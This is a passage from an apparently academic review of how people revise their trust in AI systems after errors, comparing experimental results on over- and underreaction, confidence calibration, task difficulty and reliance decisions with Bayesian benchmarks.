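They predicted that people would focus on the balls and pay too little attention to the system producing them, which they call system neglect. People who do this react in much the same way whether changes are common or rare, and whether a ball is strong or weak evidence, so they should tend to overreact when changes are rare and the evidence is weak, and underreact when changes are common and the evidence is strong.

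A fitted model supported this. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. With a 60–40 split, a blue ball should multiply the odds of a switch by 1.5, but they acted as if it multiplied them by about 2.1. With a 90–10 split, they acted as if it multiplied them by about 5.5 instead of 9. The table applies these figures to a round in which the very first ball is blue:

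| Chance of a switch | Split | Correct probability of a switch | Probability under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60–40 | 3% | 7% |
| 2% | 90–10 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 60–40 | 27% | 19% |
| 20% | 90–10 | 69% | 38% |

The raw answers are less clear. On average, people changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. With rare switches and weak evidence, the median rise after a blue ball was 2.2 points when it should have been 5.6. With common switches and strong evidence, it was 11.6 points when it should have been 23.1. The shortfall in points was larger in the second case, as Massey and Wu predicted. But people made 39% of the correct change in the first case and 50% in the second, so comparing updating slopes would not reveal the predicted pattern.

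Their second study is more convincing. They gave 32 students sequences of six balls chosen so that the correct final probability was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every condition. The students' answers were too high when switches were rare and the evidence weak, and too low when switches were common and the evidence strong. Random errors alone should have produced much the same answers in every condition. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

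In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents each time they were right. They changed their prediction 16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the ideal observer. They should have predicted blue once a ball from the blue urn was more likely than not. With rare switches and weak evidence, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. With common switches and strong evidence, they waited until it was 90%.

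People reacted too little overall when they stated probabilities and too often when they made choices. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a number may stay close to their previous one, whereas a choice between two colours doesn't allow small adjustments. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a later paper on an experiment with 30 people, reports that the system-neglect model describes both underreaction and overreaction well.

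### Surprising evidence and many possibilities

The number of possibilities a person has to consider also affects whether they overreact or underreact. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, recruited 3,856 people online for a version of the old poker-chip task. Participants knew what was in each bag and how likely the computer was to choose it. They saw one ball and then gave the probability that each bag had been chosen. The researchers compared the resulting change in the expected share of red balls with the correct change.

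With two equally likely bags, people underreacted, as in Edwards's experiments. With three, most overreacted, and the overreaction was greatest with eleven. Ba and colleagues attribute this to limited attention. People focus on the bag that best matches the ball, so after a red ball they think mainly of the reddest bag and neglect the ones in between. When participants had to click on a bag before entering its probability, they were three times as likely to start with the best match as with any other bag.

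Even with two bags, people's reactions depended on whether the ball was surprising. When one bag had a 70% chance of being chosen and the ball's colour favoured the other, people overreacted if the majority colour made up 60% or 70% of each bag and underreacted if it made up 80% or 90%. When the ball's colour favoured the likelier bag, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction.

More possibilities don't always cause overreaction. When a follow-up in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2025) removed the cues that draw attention to particular possibilities, people underreacted in both simple and complex problems, and more so in the complex ones. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) adds that ignoring one feature of a problem leads people to overreact to weak evidence and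 underreact to strong evidence, but ignoring several can make them overreact to both.

The wording of the question matters too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, found that people underreact to evidence when they judge the current state, but overreact to the same evidence when they forecast a future outcome. "Is this AI still reliable?" is a question about the current state, while "Will its next answer be right?" calls for a forecast. In Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues' *Overreaction and Working Memory*, people forecasting random series of numbers overreacted to the latest number, especially when it was of little use for predicting later ones.

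### A reliable AI that rarely fails

These findings give conflicting predictions about how people will react when a dependable AI makes a mistake. If its reliability seldom changes, system neglect should push them towards overreaction. But an error by an AI that rarely makes one is strong evidence that something has changed, which should push them towards underreaction. The nearest case in Massey and Wu's experiment combines a 2% chance of a switch with a 90–10 split, and there the two tendencies cancel out after one blue ball. After a second blue ball, the correct probability of a switch is 65%, and the fitted model gives less than 60%. If the comparison holds, people will react about correctly to a first error and too weakly to a second error straight after it. It may not hold, because AI users don't know the chance of a change or how bad the changed system would be.

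The results of Ba and colleagues also give reasons to expect either overreaction or underreaction. An error by a reliable AI is surprising, and the AI's accuracy could have many values, both of which favour overreaction. But the error is also strong evidence, and in the two-bag problem people underreacted to strong evidence even when it was surprising. The gap between judging and forecasting suggests overreaction, since most studies ask people to forecast the AI's next answer. However, Biswas and colleagues asked for that forecast and found underreaction.

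Recent experiments with AI have not settled the question. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could revise their estimate. They changed it most when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed, and less when they had been unsure. If each recommendation were right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule would require the opposite. Hearing "more likely over 21" should move someone from 50% to 75%, but only from 2% to 6%.

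That looks like another overreaction to surprise, although Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark when people don't know how the AI produces its recommendations. They also found that people updated less after an obvious mistake by the AI, but the evidence for this became mixed when they controlled for other factors. Because the AI's accuracy didn't change during the experiment, the experiment can't show whether people react correctly to signs of change.

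The strength of the recency effect may depend on the task. The students with the ship-classification aid showed a strong effect, but in the experiment by Herold and colleagues, the timing of successes hardly mattered when people thought an AI had produced them. The students watched one aid give over a hundred answers and had good reason to wonder whether it had changed, while Herold's participants saw sequences of only eight outcomes.

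When a real AI gets worse, reacting too little may be the more serious mistake. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures. An ideal observer might also regain some trust on learning of an update, because the old version's errors are weaker evidence about the new version's accuracy.

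## What one error reveals about the AI's other answers

If an AI may have changed, its latest error deserves extra weight. Some kinds of error also deserve more weight than others, a difference the counting formula leaves out. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of an error depends on how much more often an unreliable AI would make that particular error than a reliable one would.

### Confident errors

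Suppose an AI states how confident it is in each answer. A user thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is well calibrated, so that 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. Otherwise it is overconfident, and only 70% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. Before seeing any of these answers, the user should expect 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1% of them to be right.

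Now the AI gets one of these answers wrong. A well-calibrated AI does so 1% of the time and an overconfident one 30% of the time, so:

new odds = 9/1 × 1/30 = 3/10

After one error, the chance that the AI is well calibrated falls from 90% to 23%, and the expected accuracy of its 99%-confident answers falls by 19 points, to about 77%. A correct answer would have raised the expected accuracy by less than a point, to 96.9%, because an overconfident AI also gets most of these answers right.

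A user learns much less from an error on a less confident answer. Suppose the AI had reported 60% confidence in its wrong answer. If the user thinks a well-calibrated AI gets 40% of such answers wrong and an overconfident one gets 50% wrong, the error lowers the odds that the AI is well calibrated only from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1. The user should still expect 95.5% of the 99%-confident answers to be right.

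No single prior strength fits both reactions. The counting formula gives the 19-point fall when n0 is about 4 and the 0.6-point fall when n0 is about 150. With an n0 of 20, it gives a fall of 4.6 points after either error. A researcher who used that value would conclude that an ideal observer overreacts fourfold to the confident error and hardly reacts to the other. Keeping a separate count for each confidence level wouldn't solve this, because an error at one level would then have no effect on what the user expects at the others.

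The correct fall would be much smaller if the user thought that an overconfident AI would still get 95% of its 99%-confident answers right. One confident error should then lower the estimate by only a point, from 98.6% to 97.6%. (Rare catastrophic failures are harder still, because most users will never see one and so have nothing to update on.)

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

The user in this example already knows what a well-calibrated AI and an overconfident one look like. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn from experience how reliable an AI's confidence is. Each of the 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw the AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, then learned the correct answer, and earned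 one cent for each correct judgement.

The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence levels meant. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. Someone who knew how the researchers had generated the confidence levels could have judged its answers correctly 97% of the time.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
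|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

To describe this learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two changing quantities, baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence:

log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of its stated confidence

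Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at 50%. A person with a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. After each answer, both quantities change in proportion to the surprise, as in the delta rule. The change in sensitivity is also proportional to the log odds of the stated confidence. The model has separate learning rates for answers that turn out right and wrong:

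| Condition | Baseline trust, after a right answer | Baseline trust, after a wrong answer | Sensitivity, after a right answer | Sensitivity, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In the other two conditions, the rates for right and wrong answers were more similar, so people had no fixed tendency to learn more from errors.

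Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative outcomes, and that an overconfident AI's most informative outcomes are its confident mistakes. But in the overconfident condition, the AI's wrong answers typically came with about 50% confidence, and only about 2% came with more than 73%. Most participants can have seen at most one very confident mistake.

The design suggests another explanation. At 50% confidence, the log odds are zero, so sensitivity drops out of the formula and the outcome is evidence only about baseline trust. The overconfident AI's wrong answers clustered around 50% confidence, while its right answers came with high confidence. An ideal observer would therefore learn about baseline trust mostly from the errors and about sensitivity mostly from the successes. With the underconfident AI, the right answers clustered around 50%, so the pattern should reverse.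 The fitted rates match these predictions in both conditions.

The learning rates are in the same direction as an ideal observer's, but nobody knows whether they are the right size, because Li and Steyvers didn't fit an ideal observer for comparison. The model also keeps the learning rates constant for all 50 trials, which an ideal observer wouldn't do.

Participants' sensitivity ended up at 2.7 to 2.9 in the first three conditions, where the correct value was 8. That value follows from how the researchers generated the confidence levels (the two means are 2 apart on the log-odds scale, with a variance of 0.25, and 2/0.25 = 8). In the standard condition, an answer with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time, but the fitted model implies that participants put the chance at about 80%.

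That looks like underreaction, but two other things could explain it. An ideal observer who started with a sensitivity near 0.6, as participants did, would probably not reach 8 in 50 trials either, because most of the answers participants saw fit any steep slope almost equally well. Participants also never stated a probability, so the model estimates their beliefs from how often they answered "correct" or "wrong". A person who understood the AI perfectly but sometimes clicked carelessly would therefore seem to have a low sensitivity.

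The reversed condition allows a firmer conclusion. In it, 44% of participants got 60% or fewer of their last 20 judgements right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Suppose an observer is unsure whether higher confidence makes the AI moderately more likely to be right (a sensitivity of 1) or moderately less likely (−1). A typical answer in this condition, right at 27% confidence or wrong at 73%, is 2.7 times as likely if the relationship is reversed. Ten such answers multiply the odds of a reversal by about 22,000, so only someone who had practically ruled it out beforehand could reasonably have missed it after 50 answers. The participants who failed to learn ended with an average sensitivity of 0.01, which means they ignored the confidence levels rather than assuming the usual relationship. They underreacted to the evidence, or had stopped trying because only a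 cent was at stake.

### Easy errors and hard errors

AI systems don't always state their confidence, but users can usually see how hard a question is. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong one gets 96% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. The chance that it will get the next hard question right is therefore 40%. One answer should change that chance as follows:

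| The AI's answer | How often a strong AI does this | How often a weak AI does this | Likelihood ratio | Chance on the next hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, wrong | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | 27% |
| Hard question, wrong | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Easy question, right | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Hard question, right | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |

An error on an easy question should lower the estimate by 13 points, twice as much as an error on a hard one. A correct answer to a hard question should raise it by 10 points, while a correct answer to an easy one should barely change it.

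*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this the ability model and takes it from the methods examiners use to score standardized tests. The model assumes that one number describes an AI's ability and another describes a question's difficulty. It also assumes that, as questions get harder, the strong AI's success rate rises relative to the weak one's and their failure rates become more alike. (The paper prints the condition on failures in reverse, which would make errors on hard questions more damaging and contradict its own prediction.) If strong and weak systems fail on easy questions equally often, an error on an easy question reveals nothing about ability.

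The model works well for people. It is harder to apply to AI because it is hard to know which questions are easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business-school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". They suspected that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans, a habit they call human projection.

To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right, and its error rate was about the same on questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

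The researchers then asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had answered particular questions correctly, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT had. Participants tried each question themselves before giving a probability. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, predictions fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

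Another part of the experiment (231 people in the human group and 809 in the ChatGPT group) tested how people reacted to a single answer. Participants estimated the probability that a person or ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly. They then saw how the same person or ChatGPT had done on a different question, either very easy or very hard, and estimated the probability again. As the ability model predicts, participants lost more confidence after an error on an easy question than after one on a hard question, and gained more after a correct answer to a hard question than to an easy one. Based on the regression estimates, an error on an easy question lowered confidence by about 5 points more than an error on a hard one for ChatGPT, and by about 11 points more for a person.

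### Whether an observer should ignore human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux compare these beliefs with those of an ideal observer who knows that ChatGPT doesn't reason as people do. This observer therefore expects the same success rate whether people find a question easy or hard, and reacts to every error alike. By this standard, participants were wrong to treat errors on easy questions as worse.

But the participants hadn't seen the results on the 414 questions. The researchers had shown them three examples of ChatGPT at work, none of which used the mathematics questions. Suppose an observer with that information thinks it equally likely that ChatGPT's success rate falls from 95% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, as a good student's might, or stays at 80% throughout. This observer should predict 87.5% for the easiest questions and 72.5% for the hardest. If the rate is actually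 flat, those predictions will be inaccurate, but they were the right ones to make given what the observer knew. For the same reason, the observer should react somewhat more to an easy error than to a hard one, as long as it remains possible that ChatGPT does worse on harder questions.

Even Dreyfuss and Raux's formula for projection can come from Bayes' rule. In their model, people estimate how hard a question is for an AI by taking a weighted average:

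estimated AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

They derive this by assuming that a person starts with human difficulty as a best guess and then receives a noisy signal of how hard the task truly is for the AI. The weight λ is the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance of the starting guess. An ideal observer with that starting guess would use this weight.

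Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error. They say that relying on how humans would perform "could be entirely rational" for users who know very little about how an AI works. Learning about each kind of question separately would avoid the false assumption, but it might take longer. Their experiment shows that people had inaccurate beliefs about this AI, but not whether they overreacted to its errors on easy questions. Results from ChatGPT 3.5 also provide little evidence about whether current models' failures on easy questions predict failures on hard ones.

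Not knowing how an AI performs is a weaker excuse for misjudging it once people have had a chance to learn. In a later experiment, 117 participants each assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a person and saw whether the one they chose succeeded. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box.

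Some of those who chose the AI for everything may have had bad luck. If someone gave half of the 30 easy problems to the AI and half to people, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by chance. The AI's success rate was the same for both groups, so the difference between them must come from the presentation. That difference may not be a bias, because participants who met Morgan knew that it used current language-model technology, while the others had no idea what was in the box. The two groups could reasonably begin with different expectations about which problems would be hard for the AI.

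### Strange misunderstandings

People also apply human standards other than difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to one of a set of prewritten answers that people have checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and one about brands of baby food are both useless, but the first is understandable and the second is bizarre.

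The researchers selected five pairs of conversations from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but parents had rated one answer as a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly.

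The unreasonable errors lowered that estimate 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and trust ratings on a seven-point scale 75% more. At the end, 39% of the people who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the people who had seen unreasonable errors used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15).

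Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people can infer less from an unreasonable error by Dewey than from one by a person. Dewey always gives the answer that ranks highest on its own measure of similarity, and it is accurate overall despite some bizarre mistakes. An ideal observer could know all of this and still react more strongly to the bizarre mistakes, because a chatbot with a poor measure of similarity will probably make more of them. Suppose a good chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong (8% reasonably and 2% bizarrely), while a poor one gets 40% wrong (24% reasonably and 16% bizarrely). If the odds are 4 to 1 that the chatbot is good, its expected accuracy is 84%. One reasonable error should lower that to 77%, and one bizarre error should lower it to 70%, which is twice the drop.

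These figures are invented, and the real ones could make the correct difference larger or smaller than the 80% the researchers measured. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and see whether those that make bizarre mistakes are also less accurate overall. Dewey's good record shows only that an accurate chatbot can still make bizarre mistakes.

### Ten answers instead of one

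A more recent experiment found little sign that people punish errors on easy tasks more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then wrote their own prompts for new diagrams. Before each one, they bid for the right to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the diagram correctly. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what using it was worth to them.

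The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had predicted lower bids after easy errors than after hard ones, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. The averages were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a questionnaire, though, easy errors had a significantly worse effect on how useful participants expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

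Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of failure were equally easy to notice, so people knew what to expect from the tool either way. They add that bids may not be sensitive enough to show a change in beliefs.

There is also a purely Bayesian explanation, because these participants saw ten answers, while Dreyfuss and Raux's saw one. Suppose the AI answers one easy and one hard question and gets one of them wrong. Using the values in the earlier table, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if it fails the easy question and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 if it fails the hard one. Failing the easy question is stronger evidence against the AI, but answering the hard one correctly is stronger evidence in its favor, so the two differences cancel out.

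This happens because the strong AI's odds of success are six times the weak AI's on both questions (24 to 1 against 4 to 1 on the easy one, and 3 to 2 against 1 to 4 on the hard one). Changing an error into a success on either question therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by six. If that multiple is the same for every question and everyone sees the same questions, only the number of errors matters. An ideal observer with this version of the ability model would react more to a single easy error than to a single hard one in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, but would treat easy and hard errors alike in this experiment.

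An observer who gave up the ability model might also make the same average bid in both groups. Someone who learns that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and someone who learns that it fails on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Averaging the bids over a mix of diagrams could cancel these differences, even if the observer had learned a great deal from which diagrams the tool got wrong.

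The effect of the number of errors is easier to compare with a benchmark. Someone who cares only about the money would bid $0.50 times their believed chance of success, so the bids imply chances of about 54% after one error and 42% after five. Under the counting formula, belief should be 4/(n0 + 10) lower after five errors in ten than after one, which matches this 12-point drop if n0 is about 23. Anyone with a weaker prior (a smaller n0) should have dropped further and so underreacted, if the bids reflect beliefs about the tool alone. They probably don't, because participants also had to allow for their own skill at writing prompts, which the ten demonstrations didn't show.

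### Carrying a belief from one task to another

The same reasoning applies when a user moves from one kind of task to another. In the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, Biswas and colleagues found that people whose final belief about one task was 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher (about 4 in a simpler regression). The researchers assumed that a rational user would reset fully between tasks, since the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy differed between them. They therefore treat this carry-over as irrational.

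Full resetting is correct only for someone who thinks that an AI's accuracy on one task reveals nothing about its accuracy on another. Participants were using what they took to be a single system. If they thought that systems which are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning, poor grammar was evidence of poor planning. In the simplest case, where a person is equally uncertain about both tasks, the correct adjustment is:

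change in belief about the new task = ρ × change in belief about the old task

Here ρ is the correlation between accuracy on the two tasks, across all the systems the user thinks this one could be. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the user expects 70% accuracy on both grammar and travel. If ten grammar questions lower the user's estimate for grammar by 30 points, to 40%, the estimate for travel should fall by 9 points, to 61%. Starting the travel task at 70% would be an underreaction to the grammar errors.

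Much of the measured carry-over may not come from learning, because people who are more optimistic about AI give higher estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever they have seen in between. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points in 10, too little to distinguish from zero. But that comparison underestimates the carry-over, because it uses only two starting estimates per person, from the second and third tasks. Someone who happens to start the second task unusually high will also tend to finish it high, and then seems to have started the third task low after a high finish.

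The order of the tasks gives better evidence that experience on one task affects expectations about the next, because the researchers varied it and it can't depend on anyone's optimism. People initially expected the AI's accuracy on a task to be about 5 points higher if they had just finished the task with 90% accuracy than if they had just finished the one with 30%. The effect of each point of belief is probably larger than this suggests, since most people's beliefs about the two tasks differed by much less than the actual 60 points. Once the analysis included people's final beliefs about the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task had no further effect. An ideal observer would show the same pattern if its final beliefs summed up what it had learned.

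Whether people infer too much from one error therefore depends on how closely they had reason to expect the AI's abilities to be correlated. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that people draw conclusions from an AI's ability in mathematics about its ability in physics but not in literature, so they don't assume that all its abilities are equally related. People may still expect an AI to be more uniform than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how well either an AI or another person had done on them. Participants expected the AI to do better than a person and to vary less from subject to subject.

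Someone who expects an AI's ability to vary little across tasks should become noticeably more doubtful about its travel plans after one grammar error. If AI systems are more uneven than people, as Anthis and colleagues describe them, that doubt will often be misplaced. The error would come from what the person assumed about AI systems beforehand, and a benchmark that starts from the same assumption would be wrong in the same way.

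## Reliance decisions and the evidence they leave

Most people who use an AI never state a probability that its answers are right. An onlooker sees only whether they accept those answers, so changes in reliance are often the only sign of how they reacted to an error. These changes are a poor guide to changes in belief, as the earlier example about the effort of checking showed. People's choices about when to rely on the AI also affect which of its later answers they can learn from.

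### The reliance threshold

Suppose a user gets 70% of a certain type of question right and expects an AI to get 74% right, with a prior strength of 13. All wrong answers are equally bad, and the user can't tell which of the AI's answers are doubtful. The best policy is to accept them all. After one error, the counting formula lowers the user's belief about the AI's accuracy to 13 × 0.74 / 14, or 69%, and the best policy is to accept none. A correct five-point drop in belief therefore reduces reliance from 100% to zero.

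For users with other abilities, the same error should change nothing:

| User's own accuracy | AI at 74% | AI at 69% | Correct change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always rely | Always rely | None |
| 70% | Always rely | Never rely | From 100% to 0% |
| 80% | Never rely | Never rely | None |

When a user who thinks they are 70% accurate stops using the AI after an error, a researcher can infer only that the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy was above 70% before the error and below 70% afterwards. The estimate could have fallen from 71% to 69% or from 99% to 10%. Even this inference requires knowing how accurate the user thinks they are. The user may also have stopped because their opinion of their own accuracy changed, as may have happened with Lin's insulin patients, who used the algorithm more after their own mistakes.

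Averaging over many people doesn't solve the problem. If users' own accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the fall from 74% to 69% should make about 13% of them stop using the AI. If all their accuracies are between 70% and 73%, everyone should stop.

### How belief and self-confidence predicted delegation

Biswas and colleagues collected all the data this comparison needs. Before each question, participants rated how likely they thought the AI was to be right and how confident they were in their own ability, then chose whether to answer it themselves or hand it to the AI. In a regression that included both ratings, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI multiplied the odds of handing over the question by 1.21, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence multiplied them by 0.86.

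Someone who only compared the two chances of success would give them equal and opposite weight. The estimated weights were close to this pattern, at 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, with standard errors of about 0.3. This regression therefore gives only weak support to Biswas and colleagues' description of belief as the stronger influence. The difference was larger when they analysed the two separately, with weights of 1.6 to 1.8 for belief and −1.08 for self-confidence.

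Both effects were much more gradual than the sharp switch in the table. According to the regression, someone who delegates half of the time would delegate 45% of the time if their belief fell from 80% to 70%. Even a rise in belief from 0 to 100% would increase delegation at most from 28% to 72%, while someone who only wanted correct answers would go from never delegating to always delegating. Either the stated beliefs were a rough measure of what people thought, or people also cared about things besides correct answers. For instance, greater general trust in automation predicted more delegation even when the analysis controlled for belief.

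Beliefs about the AI's accuracy affected delegation most in the grammar task and least in the picture task, where people already delegated often. A threshold could produce this pattern. If people delegate whenever they think the AI is more accurate than they are, a change in their estimate of its accuracy gives them no reason to change their choice as long as the estimate stays well above their own accuracy.

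### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

The user in the threshold example had to treat all the AI's answers alike. People can usually look at each question and decide whether to follow the AI, and Guo and colleagues' framework measures how well they do this.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. Each scan either shows a fracture or doesn't, so either the doctor or the AI is right each time, but not both. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 sharp scans and on 30% of the 40 blurred ones.

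The rational baseline is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the same adviser throughout. Always following the AI gives 48 + 12 = 60 correct answers and always following the doctor gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational benchmark is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who can choose case by case. That means following the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76. This decision-maker sides with the AI in 60 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. (The definition leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI agree, because there the final answer doesn't show whom the decision-maker followed.)

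A real doctor may score below 76 by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong scans. To separate these causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at the doctor's reliance level. The gap between that score and the benchmark is the reliance loss. The rest of the shortfall is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

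Now suppose the doctor sees the AI make a striking mistake on a blurred scan and becomes more careful. The table compares 100 disagreements before the mistake with 100 similar ones afterwards:

| | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on sharp scans | 50 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Follows the AI on blurred scans | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Reliance level | 70% | 50% |
| Expected correct answers | 62 | 65 |
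| Best score at this reliance level | 72 | 70 |
| Reliance loss | 4 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 10 | 5 |

The doctor's reliance fell by 20 points and went from slightly too high to slightly too low, which looks like an overreaction. Yet the doctor now gets three more scans right, because most of the lost reliance was on blurred scans, where the AI does badly. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 16, to make experiments comparable.)

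Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them.

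In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that deciding case by case whether to follow it could barely improve on always following it. After such an AI made an error, almost any drop in reliance would make people's judgments less accurate, even if they had revised their beliefs about the AI sensibly.

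How much an AI adds also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as its user. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI's marginal value as how much the best achievable decisions improve when its information is added to what the user already knows. A highly accurate AI that repeats what the user already knows has little marginal value, so a less accurate one that provides new information may add more. Some errors therefore matter more for reliance than others. If the user would have made the same mistake alone, following the AI did not make the decision worse, and the mistake is no evidence about which of them is right when they disagree.

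### What the framework needs to judge a reaction

To apply the framework before and after an error, a researcher needs the payoffs, the correct answers, the AI's answers and the answers the person would have given alone. People have to give their own answers before they see the AI's, and answering first can change their behaviour. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who did not.

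The researcher also needs many disagreements between the user and the AI, both before and after the error. If the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the user is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about one question in four. Ten questions after an error would then yield only two or three disagreements, so changing the user's decision on one of them would move the reliance level by a third or a half.

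Small samples also distort the benchmark. If every question is different and the calculation treats the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, the rational decision-maker knows in advance who will be right. Guo and colleagues use this calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar questions and estimate how often the AI is right in each group.

A more basic difficulty is that the framework's rational decision-maker already knows how often the AI is right on each kind of case, so it learns nothing from an error and the appropriate level of reliance doesn't change. This assumption works for measuring lost performance. But to judge how people react to an error, the researcher has to replace the known probabilities with the beliefs an ideal observer would hold at each moment, which again requires a prior.

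Suppose the doctor's ideal observer lowers its estimate for sharp scans from 80% to 70% after an error on one. Relying on the AI is still the better choice for those scans, so the appropriate reliance level stays at 60% and the doctor should change nothing. If the estimate fell to 45%, the level would drop to zero. Because people's reliance can drift as they gain practice, a comparison group that sees a correct answer at the same point would help separate that drift from the reaction to the error.

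### When an error is severe

The calculations so far assume that every wrong answer costs the same. Suppose instead that a user has checked 1,000 of an AI's answers and found 100 errors, which cost $1,000 in total. Accepting an answer without checking it therefore costs $1 on average. Checking an answer costs $2, so the user stops checking. The next error costs $2,000. The estimated error rate rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%, but the average cost of accepting an answer triples to $3. If the record is the best guide to future costs, the user should go back to checking every answer.

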